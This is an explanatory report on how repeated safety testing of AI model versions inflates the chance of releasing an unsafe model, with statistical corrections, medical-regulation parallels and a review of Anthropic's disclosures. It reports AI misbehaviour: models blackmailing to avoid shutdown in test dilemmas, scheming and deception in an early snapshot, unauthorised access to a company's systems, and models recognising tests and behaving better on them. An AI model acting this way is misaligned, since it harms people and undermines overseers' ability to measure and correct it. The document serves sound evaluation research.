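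Feng, Emerson and Simon count errors in two ways that correspond closely to the campaign risk and the unsafe share. One is the expected number of bad approvals in a given period, which is never smaller than the chance of making at least one. The other is the number of bad approvals divided by the number of approved versions that clearly improved on earlier ones (plus one, to avoid dividing by zero). They avoided dividing by the total number of approvals because a company could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two equivalent models. An AI developer who reports that only 2% of its releases were unsafe could similarly have diluted the figure with many trivial releases.

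### Fixes aimed at the test's own prompts

Everything so far assumes that the test measures the new version as fairly as the old one, which is no longer true if the developer uses the test's prompts to fix the model. Suppose a model with a 3% failure rate gives harmful responses to 12 of the 400 prompts. The developer trains it to refuse those 12 and runs the same test again. The model now has no failures, which would normally rule out any true failure rate above about 0.75%, at a 5% error rate. But if it has learned only to refuse those 12 prompts, its failure rate on new prompts is still 3%.

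Most fixes do more than that, and how much more depends on what caused the failures. Suppose the model has several separate faults, each causing harmful responses to a small share q of all possible prompts, and together they produce a 3% failure rate. The developer completely repairs every fault that the 400 prompts exposed. Each fault has probability (1 − q)^400 of escaping the test, so the average failure rate after the repairs is 3% × (1 − q)^400.

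| Faults in the model | Share of prompts each fault affects | Failures on the old 400 prompts after repair | Average true failure rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0 | 0.05% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 0 | 2.9% |

The repair succeeds when the model has three common faults, because the test finds nearly all of them, but it achieves almost nothing when there are 300 rare ones. The model scores perfectly on the old prompts in every row, so the developer needs new prompts to tell these cases apart.

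Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case for their data-analysing agents. A new version could pass the stored test by copying a sound method's decisions on every case, yet be wrong on all new data.

Some development systems nonetheless judge new versions on the cases used to repair them. *AgentDevel* (2026), for example, presents a method for improving AI agents that treats each revision as a release candidate, runs it on those cases, and counts how many went from failing to passing and how many went from passing to failing. This is a good way to notice that a repair has broken something else, but it is weak evidence for release. In the example above, a model that had only memorised 12 refusals would show 12 repairs and no new faults.

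Anthropic published a real case after tests placed its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas and some chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that first training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that used different situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

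They then trained the model on conversations that looked nothing like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This matched the earlier improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues think training on material that resembles a test is sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's safety training). This fits the table, since a narrow problem is like a single common fault. But they saw the blackmail as a sign of a much broader weakness, which training on one kind of dilemma would hide.

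Repeatedly changing a model to do better on a test can also produce fixes that carry over to new situations. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for remedies to ten alignment failures, one at a time. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour and checked the result on safety benchmarks. The researchers then checked the best methods on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and in open-ended audits, and the improvements held up. This is good evidence that optimising for a test can produce real improvements, though the researchers could show this only because they had kept some tests back.

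The Alignment Forum post argues that using a misalignment test to reject models is a good idea but that training against one is "doomed". If a developer trains on the test until the model passes, unsafe versions pass almost as often as safe ones, and the unsafe share of releases returns to the 50% or 90% that rerunning gives. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects this sharp division because almost every training objective has some connection with safety. It recommends using some measures in training and keeping others out of it, since the ones left out determine how well the developer can still measure alignment.

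A developer whose model fails a release test faces this choice directly. The 12 harmful responses are the most useful information available for repairing the model, and ignoring them would waste the main benefit of the test. But once the developer has used them, those 400 prompts can no longer show whether the repaired version is within the limit, so the next release test needs new prompts.

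## Correcting for a series of model versions

New prompts make each version's test fair, but the campaign risk still grows with the number of versions tested. A correction keeps this risk at 5%, either by limiting which versions the developer may test or by making each test harder to pass.

### One frozen version, with the existing model as fallback

The simplest correction is to run the release test on only one version. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer trains, compares and repairs candidates freely on development data, then picks one and freezes it. The developer tests the frozen model once for release, on data the developer has never used. If the model fails, the attempt ends and the existing model stays in service.

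This test can use the full 5%, however many candidates the developer searched. The developer did not use the release prompts to choose the frozen model, so for those prompts it is a single fixed model. If its true failure rate is at or above the limit, the model passes at most 5% of the time.

Keeping the existing model as a fallback adds no risk in Zhang and colleagues' setting, where a new version must not be worse than the old one by more than a set tolerance. The existing model is no worse than itself, so keeping it can't break that rule. This argument fails when the limit is absolute. An existing model with a 4% failure rate stays at 4% even if the limit is lower, and a company testing its first model can only fall back on not releasing.

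The drawback is that the developer gets only one try with each set of prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 400-prompt test 43% of the time, so more often than not the developer has to collect new prompts and try again.

Requiring a pass in every risk category makes it still harder for a better version to pass, although each category can be tested at the full 5% level. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 512 examples per category, a new version that was slightly better than the old one in every category passed 96% of the time with one category, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per category, it passed almost every time.

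### A list of candidates fixed in advance

A developer with ten candidates ready to test can divide the 5% equally, testing each at an error rate of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false pass is then at most the sum of the ten separate chances, which is 5%. Zhang and colleagues note that all the candidates may take the same test, because this bound holds however much their results overlap. The developer must fix the list of candidates before seeing any results, and may then release whichever passing candidate is most useful. In the earlier simulation with 100 slightly harmful candidates, this correction cut harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%.

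At a significance level of 0.5%, the 400-prompt test allows one failure instead of three, and the chance of passing for the model with a 1% failure rate falls from 43% to 9%. A model with no failures needs 149 responses to pass if it is the only candidate, 263 if there are ten candidates, and 377 if there are 100. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 114 responses.

Instead of dividing the error rate among the candidates, the developer can fix the order of the tests in advance, test each candidate at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The developer may release any candidate that passed before then. A false pass can occur only if the first candidate in the order that is at or above the limit passes, and that happens at most 5% of the time.

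The order of testing matters a lot. Suppose there are five candidates, each tested on its own 400 prompts. If the first has a true failure rate of 3% and the other four 0.5%, testing in a fixed order stops at the first candidate 99.8% of the time, and the developer then releases nothing. An equal split passes at least one of the four good candidates 87% of the time. If all five have a rate of 1%, the fixed order passes at least one 43% of the time and the equal split 38%.

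Testing in a fixed order suits a range of settings for one system, such as a filter with ten levels of strictness. The developer starts with the strictest level, relaxes the filter one step at a time until a test fails, and releases the loosest level that passed. This method does not help a developer who repairs a version after it fails and tests it again, because testing must stop at the first failure.

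### A series with no planned end

A developer who repairs each failed version can't list the versions in advance and may not know how many there will be. The solution is to give each attempt a smaller share of the error rate than the one before, with shares that never add up to more than the total. If δ is the error rate for the whole series, Sun and colleagues give attempt number r the share

6δ / (π² · r²).

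A developer can divide an overall error rate δ among model versions by testing the kth version at level 6δ/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these levels add up to exactly δ over an endless series of versions. This resembles alpha spending in a clinical trial, except that the developer divides the error rate among versions instead of interim analyses and doesn't need to plan the number of versions in advance.

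The table applies the formula to the safety test, with δ at 5% and a 2% limit. It assumes fresh prompts for each attempt.

| Attempt | Error rate for this attempt | Responses needed with no failures | Failures allowed in 400 | 1% model passes on 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 5% | 149 | 3 | 43% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 173 | 2 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 242 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 282 | 1 | 9% |
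| 5 | 0.12% | 333 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 401 | cannot pass | 0% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 629 | cannot pass | 0% |

From the tenth attempt on, no model can pass a 400-prompt test, so the developer has to enlarge the test as the campaign goes on. An uncorrected test needs roughly 1,000 prompts to give a 1% model about an 80% chance of passing, and the corrected test at the tenth attempt needs roughly 2,900.

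In return, the campaign risk stays at or below 5% however many versions the developer tests. If repairs never work and every version keeps a 3% failure rate, one is certain to pass the uncorrected certificate rule eventually. Under the shrinking shares, the chance that any version ever passes is at most 5%, and with 400-prompt tests it is below 0.1%.

Failed attempts also use up their share of the allowed error. If only releases counted, a developer could resubmit after every failure at the same error rate, and the campaign risk would grow as it does without a correction. The method therefore works only if the developer counts every attempt.

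Other schedules work equally well if their shares add up to 5% or less. A developer who is sure of stopping after five attempts can give each one 1%. Every attempt then needs 228 clean responses, including the fifth, which would otherwise need 333. This uses up the full 5%, so no share is left for a sixth attempt.

### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues built these shares into a method they call continual validation. It covers AI agents that analyse data and then make a yes-or-no claim, such as that a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The method aims to limit the agent's false-claim rate, which is how often it claims an effect when there is none. This rate corresponds to a model's true failure rate in the safety test.

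Sun and colleagues aim to keep the chance of a false claim at or below 5% for every decision, however often developers change the agent. They accept a 0.5% risk of ever approving a bad version, and lower the limit for each version to 4.52% to leave room for it. Of the 0.5%, they reserve 0.1 percentage points for errors in measuring a reference analysis, which is a standard statistical method run at a strict setting. The updates share the other 0.4 points according to the formula.

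The agent starts with the reference analysis, or a more cautious version of it. When somebody proposes an update, the validator freezes the new version and only then simulates new datasets in which the claim is false. It does this for many scenarios, such as different numbers of patients and dropout rates, and adds scenarios if the new version uses a kind of information that the existing scenarios held constant. The new version and the reference analysis are both run on every dataset.

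The validator then calculates two upper bounds on the new version's false-claim rate in each scenario and uses the lower one. The first is calculated directly from the number of false claims. The second starts from the known bound for the reference analysis, adds an upper bound on the false claims that only the new version makes, and subtracts a lower bound on those that only the reference makes. If the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario, the new version goes into service. Otherwise the current version stays.

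By the main theorem, the chance of ever approving a version that exceeds the 4.52% limit in any tested scenario is at most 0.5%, however many updates there are and whoever proposes them. A version that exceeds the limit in some scenario can pass only if the bound for that scenario comes out too low. At attempt r, the probability of this is no greater than that attempt's share of the 0.5%, and adding up the shares gives the total. The result holds even if the proposer studies all the earlier test data, because each new version is tested on data generated after it was written.

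Comparing a version with the reference analysis saves a lot of computing. In one worked case, a version that never adds a false claim needs about 1,400 datasets per scenario to pass at the first update, while a version tested without the comparison needs about 28,000. At the thousandth update, the version tested with the comparison still needs only about 4,050.

### Two experiments with agents that keep changing

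Sun and colleagues tested the method on an agent that judges whether two drug products are equivalent and another that decides whether to launch a new shopping app feature. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acted as the developer. It was instructed to make the agent more useful and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. They repeated this 20 times for each of five approval rules.

One rule accepted every update. Another accepted an update if it raised the agent's power, here the chance that the agent makes a claim when the claim is true. The stored-test rule checked every update on the same simulated datasets. The fixed-menu rule tested a list of settings once, in a fixed order, and accepted only settings that had passed. The table gives power as a share of what would be reached by an ideal validator that knows every version's true false-claim rate and accepts only valid improvements.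 Shares above 100% come from invalid versions.

| Approval rule | Drug agent: runs that exceeded 5% | Drug agent: highest false-claim rate | Drug agent: power | Launch agent: runs that exceeded 5% | Launch agent: highest false-claim rate | Launch agent: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 129% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% | 107% |
| Accept if power rises | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 134% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% | 255% |
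| Stored test | 4 of 20 | 6.0% | 90% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 98% |
| Fixed menu | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 52% | 0 of 20 | 4.3% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 82% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 96% |

In one run, the developer model proposed checking the launch results every day, which is optional stopping. The proposal failed validation, which found a false-claim rate of up to 17%. The developer model then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only if the p-value was below 0.0004 and used a threshold of 0.0414 on the last day. This version passed, and it closely resembles Haybittle and Peto's rule for clinical trials.

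The stored test did as well as continual validation on the launch agent. On the drug agent, every version that it wrongly passed exceeded 5% only in scenarios that the stored set lacked, near a level of variability where the drug rules change, so these failures didn't come from overfitting. Continual validation caught these versions because it adds scenarios when an agent starts to use new information. The experiments therefore support broad test coverage more than they support fresh data or shrinking shares.

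In another experiment, Sun and colleagues wrote four updates that behaved normally at the sample sizes being tested but loosened the analysis at other sizes. Validation on fixed scenarios accepted all four in each of three runs, and false-claim rates at the untested sizes reached 9.8%. When the validator also drew random scenarios after each freeze, it rejected all four every time. In ordinary runs, adding the random scenarios lowered the drug agent's power only slightly, from 82% to 79% of the ideal.

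The 20 runs can't confirm a 0.5% risk by themselves, because zero failures in 20 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. The guarantee comes from the theorem, which assumes that the simulations match reality and that a version can't distinguish a simulated study from a real one.

The method also depends on simulating many studies at low cost. Each check of the drug agent used about 447 million simulated studies and took 18 minutes on one graphics processor, because the validator ran only the fixed decision rule and never called the language model. Running the full agent on the 500,000 studies of a single scenario would have cost about $750,000. A chatbot's safety test has to run the model, because it judges the model's own responses.

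### Testing every version on the same prompts

Ten attempts with shrinking shares of the allowed error probability need at least 3,229 fresh prompts in total, even if no version ever fails on one. In medicine, each test example may require a patient's record and an expert diagnosis. Reusing one test set would be much cheaper, but the developer may learn its contents from the results and fit later versions to it.

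In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" in *Science*. The developer never sees the test set and can only ask for scores. If a model's score on the test set is close to its score on the development data, the procedure returns the development score, which the developer already has. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. The developer therefore learns little about any single test example.

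Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) write in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that existing methods of this kind need immensely large datasets before their theoretical guarantees apply. On the 400-prompt test, models with failure rates of 1% and 2% differ by an average of four failures, and noise large enough to hide individual answers could easily exceed that difference.

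Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead let the developer learn only whether each version passed. After one test the developer can be in two situations, after two tests in four, and so on. A campaign of T versions can therefore involve at most 2^T − 1 different tests, however the developer reacts to the results, and dividing the 5% error rate among all of them keeps the overall rate within 5%. With ten versions there are 1,023 possible tests, each is allowed an error rate of about 0.005%, and a version needs 492 clean responses to pass.

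A release campaign that ends at the first pass needs a much smaller correction. The developer tests another version only after getting the result "failed", so the ten tests can follow only one path. Each test can have an error rate of 0.5%, and the same 263 prompts could be used for all ten.

This restricts the developer heavily. They cannot see the number of failures or the harmful responses, and must use separate development prompts to find and fix faults. An outside evaluator would have to hold the test set.

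For developers who keep updating after a release, Feng, Pennello and colleagues loosen the correction further by recycling the error rate. When a version passes, its share goes to later versions. If the developer gives the whole 5% to the first version and passes it on after each approval, the result is the fixed-order rule. Recycling doesn't help a developer whose versions keep failing, because only a pass frees any of the error rate. But if a new version resembles the ones that just failed, their results are correlated, and a second refinement can use that correlation to loosen the threshold. In the researchers' experiments, these procedures controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates than the earlier methods.

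### Approval policies for medical software

A company may update a diagnostic program every month for years, so regulators of medical software face a very long series of versions. Feng, Emerson and Simon's study of "bio-creep" showed the danger of comparing each update only with the last approved version. They designed policies that compare each update with every approved version and also limit the total error.

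Comparing each update only with the original program can also let performance decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a company whose updates improved for a while and then alternated between better and worse. This policy kept approving versions that were better than the original but worse than ones it had already approved, and it ended at a sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) of 74.9%, against 79.9% for the error-limiting policies.

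Their policies also address "alpha-death", the statisticians' term for a shrinking budget that eventually makes approval nearly impossible. They limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time steps, and when a test drops out of the window, its share becomes available again. One policy also adds budget each time a version proves clearly better than earlier ones. The guarantee then covers any one window but not the program's whole life. Feng, Emerson and Simon concede that they can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

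An AI developer must also decide what counts as one series. If each release campaign is allowed its own 5% chance of a false pass, a developer with 20 campaigns could have up to a 64% chance of at least one.

According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), these methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. When Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a case in which the ranking of versions kept changing, their policy had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Prompts for a safety test similarly become outdated as users find new ways around a model's training.

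### Do the corrections block safe models?

Developers can object that corrections will keep good models from users. The image-recognition experiment seems to support this, because Zhang and colleagues' certificate rejected every upgrade even though further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9% in five of the ten runs.

But those refusals came from the small test set, not from correcting for a series. Each upgrade had one test at the full 5% level. With only 35 to 37 examples per class, the margin for uncertainty was about 41 percentage points, against a tolerance of 3. A new model would have had to beat the old one by about 38 points, which is impossible when the old one is already right more than 90% of the time.

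The statistical method is partly at fault because it uses only the range of possible scores. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would take about 6,658 examples per class just to bring the margin below the tolerance. A more sensitive test could count the examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Finding none in 99 examples would rule out a loss of 3 points or more at a 5% error rate. But this test would still need nearly three times as many examples per class as they had.

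Continual validation better shows the drawbacks of a correction when data are plentiful. For the drug agent, it refused 81 of 198 updates, of which 62 were above the 4.52% limit and 19 were too close to it to tell. With a fifth as much simulated data, it refused 17 valid updates, and the agent's power fell from 82% to 74% of the ideal. In the medical simulations, the drawback was mostly delay. When every update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.7% under the policy that earns extra budget, 79.0% under one that approved everything, and 68.2% with no updates.

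The correction affects a developer with a few hundred prompts much more, as the fall from 43% to 24% at the first attempt shows. The developer can reduce this effect by doing more of the work on development prompts and submitting fewer versions, or by making the evidence cheaper. Zhou, Xie and Liu's method uses an AI judge to reduce the number of human labels, but it guarantees the error rate for only one update at a time, so a developer would still have to divide the allowed error rate into shares for a series of updates. At the tenth share, the method would need roughly 2.4 times as many draws as at 5%, but less than 2.4 times as many labels, because a prompt drawn again keeps its label.

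The objection is strongest when the existing model is unsafe. Suppose it has a 4% failure rate and the new version has 2.5%. The new version should fail a test with a 2% limit, but keeping the existing model leaves users with the worse one. A regulator could allow the release if the developer shows that the new version is safer than the one it replaces. That is a different claim, and testing it has its own error rate. 400 prompts would usually be too few to establish it.

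## What developers do and what they disclose

Correcting for repeated testing requires numbers that usually only the developer has, such as how many versions it tested and how many runs it discarded. The main public source is the system card, a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe the tests it ran. In May 2025, one system card led to an argument about whether the developer had in effect kept testing until its model passed.

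### The argument over Claude 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included an "alignment assessment", which looked for deception, hidden goals and similar misbehaviour. In a passage quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2025), Anthropic said it had tested the model "continuously throughout finetuning", the later part of training that shapes how a model behaves. Anthropic reported on the final model and on earlier snapshots, or checkpoints, and wrote that none of the snapshots it tested showed significant signs of systematic deception or of sandbagging (deliberately hiding abilities during a test).

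The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that Anthropic's testing process would stop a misaligned model from being released. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots and used the results to steer the training. It also seemed to follow an unstated rule of training until enough tests passed and then releasing that snapshot. A model released under such a rule is certain to pass, so passing is little evidence of whether it is safe.

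On this view, a bad model might pass because it recognised the tests and behaved well in order to be released, or because training had removed the bad behaviour only in the situations that the tests covered. nostalgebraist added that the released model could be the first snapshot to pass by chance, with the same tendencies as the snapshots that failed, and that other tests of the same kind would reveal those tendencies.

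Two co-authors of the assessment replied. One wrote that the actual rule was closer to continuing until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. If the team had used a lot of information from one test in training, it relied more on other tests when making the decision.

The other co-author thought that nostalgebraist had mostly misdescribed the process. The team had relied mainly on searches for inputs that would make the model misbehave, and much less on fixed sets of prompts. It hadn't put much effort into repeated testing and fixing for this release, and it had documented some behaviours, including blackmail, with little or no attempt to fix them. The team didn't understand why the model resorted to blackmail, and the only specific fix available was to train on scenarios like those in the test, which it considered too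 narrow. In Anthropic's later experiments, that kind of training lowered the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits, which suggests that the team was right.

The same co-author also stressed that the assessment was never a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy). Claude Opus 4 was not aligned enough for such an argument to rest mostly on its alignment. The main reason to think the release was safe was that the model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

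Both sides made concessions. The co-authors agreed that the assessment was an incomplete pilot that could have been much more rigorous, and that the team had not held back any test until the end. One of them conceded that searching for bad inputs has the same problem, because a team can keep fixing a model until its best searches find nothing. nostalgebraist doubted that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive, and trusted Anthropic's judgment partly because the company had unpublished evidence.

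nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to hold some tests back and run them only on the final model, as in the procedure with one frozen version that Zhang and colleagues describe. But nostalgebraist also saw the difficulty. If the model fails such a test, the developer will presumably fix the model, and the test has then become a guide to training like the others.

The second co-author accepted that nostalgebraist's description was accurate for some "pretty mundane" behaviours, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. The 400-prompt test measures that behaviour. So for the kind of test most likely to have a numerical limit, the two sides more or less agree that there was repeated testing, with the results fed back into training.

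The co-authors' version of the stopping rule is also optional stopping, and its standard depends on the cost of delay. Suppose a developer normally allows up to 8 failures in 400 responses but would accept 10 in the last week before a launch. A model with a true failure rate of 3% then has a 34% chance of passing that week instead of 15%. A judgment about severity can also be stricter than a count, since one alarming response may be enough to hold up a release, but nobody can calculate a false-pass rate for this kind of rule.

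The first co-author made the good counterargument that tests on earlier snapshots add evidence, because a model that hid its aims would probably have slipped up at some point in its development. If each of ten snapshots had an independent 20% chance of revealing the problem, the team would see it at least once 89% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because successive snapshots resemble one another. Testing many snapshots strengthens the evidence when the developer counts early failures against later versions, but weakens it when the developer trains away each failure and then disregards it.

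### What a count of snapshots can mean

A developer who writes "we tested ten snapshots" could have followed any of several procedures. Suppose all ten have a true failure rate of 3%, each is tested on 400 fresh prompts, and the developer uses the score rule with a 2% limit.

| What the developer did | Chance of releasing a model that should fail |
|---|---|
| Tested nine snapshots to guide training, then ran one release test on the tenth | 15% |
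| Released the first snapshot that passed | 81% |
| Released the snapshot with the fewest failures, if it passed | 81% |
| Added up all ten results and applied the limit to the total | under 0.1% |

The Claude 4 system card documents that Anthropic tested snapshots throughout finetuning, and its co-authors confirmed in replies that the results influenced training. Nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic released the first snapshot to pass, but the co-authors denied this for most of the assessment.

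Retesting a model on new prompts makes a lucky draw fairly easy to expose. If the developer picks the best of the ten snapshots, that snapshot will have about 7 failures on average, or 1.8%. One more test on new prompts would give about 12 failures, and the model would fail that test 85% of the time under the score rule and 99.8% of the time under the certificate rule. A developer who believes its released model was not a lucky draw can therefore show this with one extra run, provided it publishes the result either way.

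### Testing one version and releasing another

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), evaluated an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally. Anthropic continued training and wrote that it expected a new evaluation to be more reassuring, but Apollo did not evaluate the final model.

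*Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this with a software security audit. If auditors find only easy problems and the company fixes them, nobody should call the system audited, because the auditors may have spent their time on those and missed the hard ones. The audit should start again on the release candidate. The post also notes that Anthropic's safety policy required it to seek feedback from outside experts, but did not require an outside audit to approve the release.

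This is the engineers' shorter routine, which leaves out the final test. Anthropic ran its own tests on the final model, so only outside testing was missing. Apollo's result was the most alarming one in the document, and retesting after a fix matters most when the original failure was serious. Anthropic's expectation may well have been correct, but Anthropic had an interest in releasing the model.

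Anthropic's later publications also mention versions that never reach users. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January 2026 test that accidentally connected "an early version of Claude Opus 4.6" to the open internet, where the model gained access to a real company's systems. Running demanding tests on early versions is sensible because it helps developers find problems, but it doesn't show which result decided the release.

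### Reruns, corrections and moving limits

The clearest disclosures of reruns concern tests of ability, where a company has the opposite incentive, to score high. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a correction to the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved check flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still got eight right, and the score for a team of agents fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which matches the loss of three of the benchmark's 1,266 problems.

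This is a good example of a disclosed rerun. Anthropic reported how many items it repeated, why, and what changed, and it also looked for faults that would lower its own score. It stated that, among the single-agent setups, it rechecked only the best-scoring one. That is enough for the headline number but makes comparisons between setups less reliable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that the model was trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. Anthropic had actually trained it on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The company replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. Readers of the first version would have misunderstood what the score measured. In a safety test, such a mistake could hide the fact that a model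 had trained on the test prompts.

By 2026 Anthropic was also publishing risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The alignment assessment has a bigger role in these reports than it had in 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this with four claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Because the assessment now helps support a formal argument about risk, Anthropic can no longer fully answer criticism of it by saying that it isn't part of a safety case.

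Anthropic says that each of the four claims makes misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four can go wrong independently. Pollanen's calculation for correlated tests shows that the benefit of several checks shrinks quickly when they share a weakness. Experience with earlier models probably shares a weakness with tests on the current one, because both depend on somebody noticing the misbehaviour.

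The same report includes updated thresholds, among them the one for AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed that part of the report with access to non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, for instance if the old wording measured the wrong thing. But readers can't judge whether a model stayed below a threshold unless they know which wording applied on the day of the test and whether the company had seen the results before changing it.

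Another gap concerns models that recognise tests, the first of nostalgebraist's two worries. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

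Suppose a model recognises 43% of the prompts in the 400-prompt test as tests and always behaves well on those. If its failure rate in real use is 3%, its failure rate on the test is 1.7%, and its chance of passing the score rule in one run rises from 15% to 75%. This example is pessimistic, since audits with elaborate scenarios differ from simple harmful requests and recognising a test may change the answer only occasionally. But repeating the test can't correct the error, and choosing among snapshots by test score would favour those that recognise tests best.

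Anthropic attracts much of this criticism because it publishes enough to argue about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He was moderately reassured, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst. Ranking developers by the number of problems outsiders have found in their reports would be a mistake, because a company that publishes less gives critics less to examine.

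### Registering a test before running it

Medicine faced the problem of missing results long before AI companies did. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a way that implied success. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

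Trial registration is the main remedy. Before the first patient enrols, the investigators file a public entry that gives the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that investigators had not registered at the start. Registration lets anyone see that a trial took place even if its results never appear, and check whether the investigators switched to a different outcome after seeing the data.

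Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large heart and lung trials funded by one American institute and published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard of ordinary care, so registering the main outcome in advance can't explain the whole drop. But the drop is so large that freedom to choose the outcome afterwards probably explains part of the earlier success.

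A developer could register a release test in the same way, and writing the entry would take almost no effort. It would list the frozen version, the limit, the number of prompts, the pass rule, any planned looks, the faults that would invalidate a run, and the number of earlier versions in the campaign.

Registration alone doesn't stop a developer from rehearsing, because an AI test is so easy to repeat. A developer can run a 400-prompt test twenty times in an afternoon and register it the next morning. A drug company can't secretly run a 700-patient trial to see how it turns out and then register it, because hospitals, doctors and patients would know. Registration works better if an outside party supplies new prompts after the developer has registered the test and frozen the model, because private rehearsals on other prompts are then just development work.

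### Reporting standards and developers' own advice

STREAM is a standard for how model reports describe tests of dangerous abilities. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It started with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Among other things, it asks developers to report which model version they tested, the number of runs, and the uncertainty in the score.

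Those items would let a reader see whether a published figure is an average or the best of several runs. Reporting the best run is cautious when a test measures a dangerous ability, but it makes the model look safer when the test measures harmful behaviour, so a standard written for one kind of test needs care when applied to the other. A developer could also truthfully report that it ran a test three times on the released version and leave out nine earlier versions that failed. For a release threshold, the standard would have to cover the whole testing campaign, including earlier versions.

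*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), is one of a series of posts by a network of government bodies that test AI. It treats good reporting as necessary for informed deployment decisions and recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand and trust a result.

In its November 2026 advice, *Building strong safety evaluations*, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its abilities. Anthropic says that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. It adds that safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

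Both uses are legitimate, but the same prompts can't serve both. In Anthropic's *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, Martin (2026) advises customers who build applications on Claude to improve them one change at a time and to keep a held-out set of examples to catch overfitting. This is close to what nostalgebraist had asked Anthropic to do with its own models a year earlier, although Martin was writing about app performance, not release decisions.

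Martin also warns against choosing test cases because the current model fails on them, since such a test measures one model's particular weaknesses. In safety testing, this practice makes the next version look better than it is. Suppose that 120 of 400 prompts each make a model fail one time in ten. One run finds about 12 failures, and the developer collects those 12 prompts into a test for the next version. Even if the model hasn't changed, it will fail on only about one of them. The developer could accurately report a 90% improvement, but it would come entirely from how the developer chose the prompts. To avoid this, the developer can rerun the old version on the 12 prompts alongside the new one.

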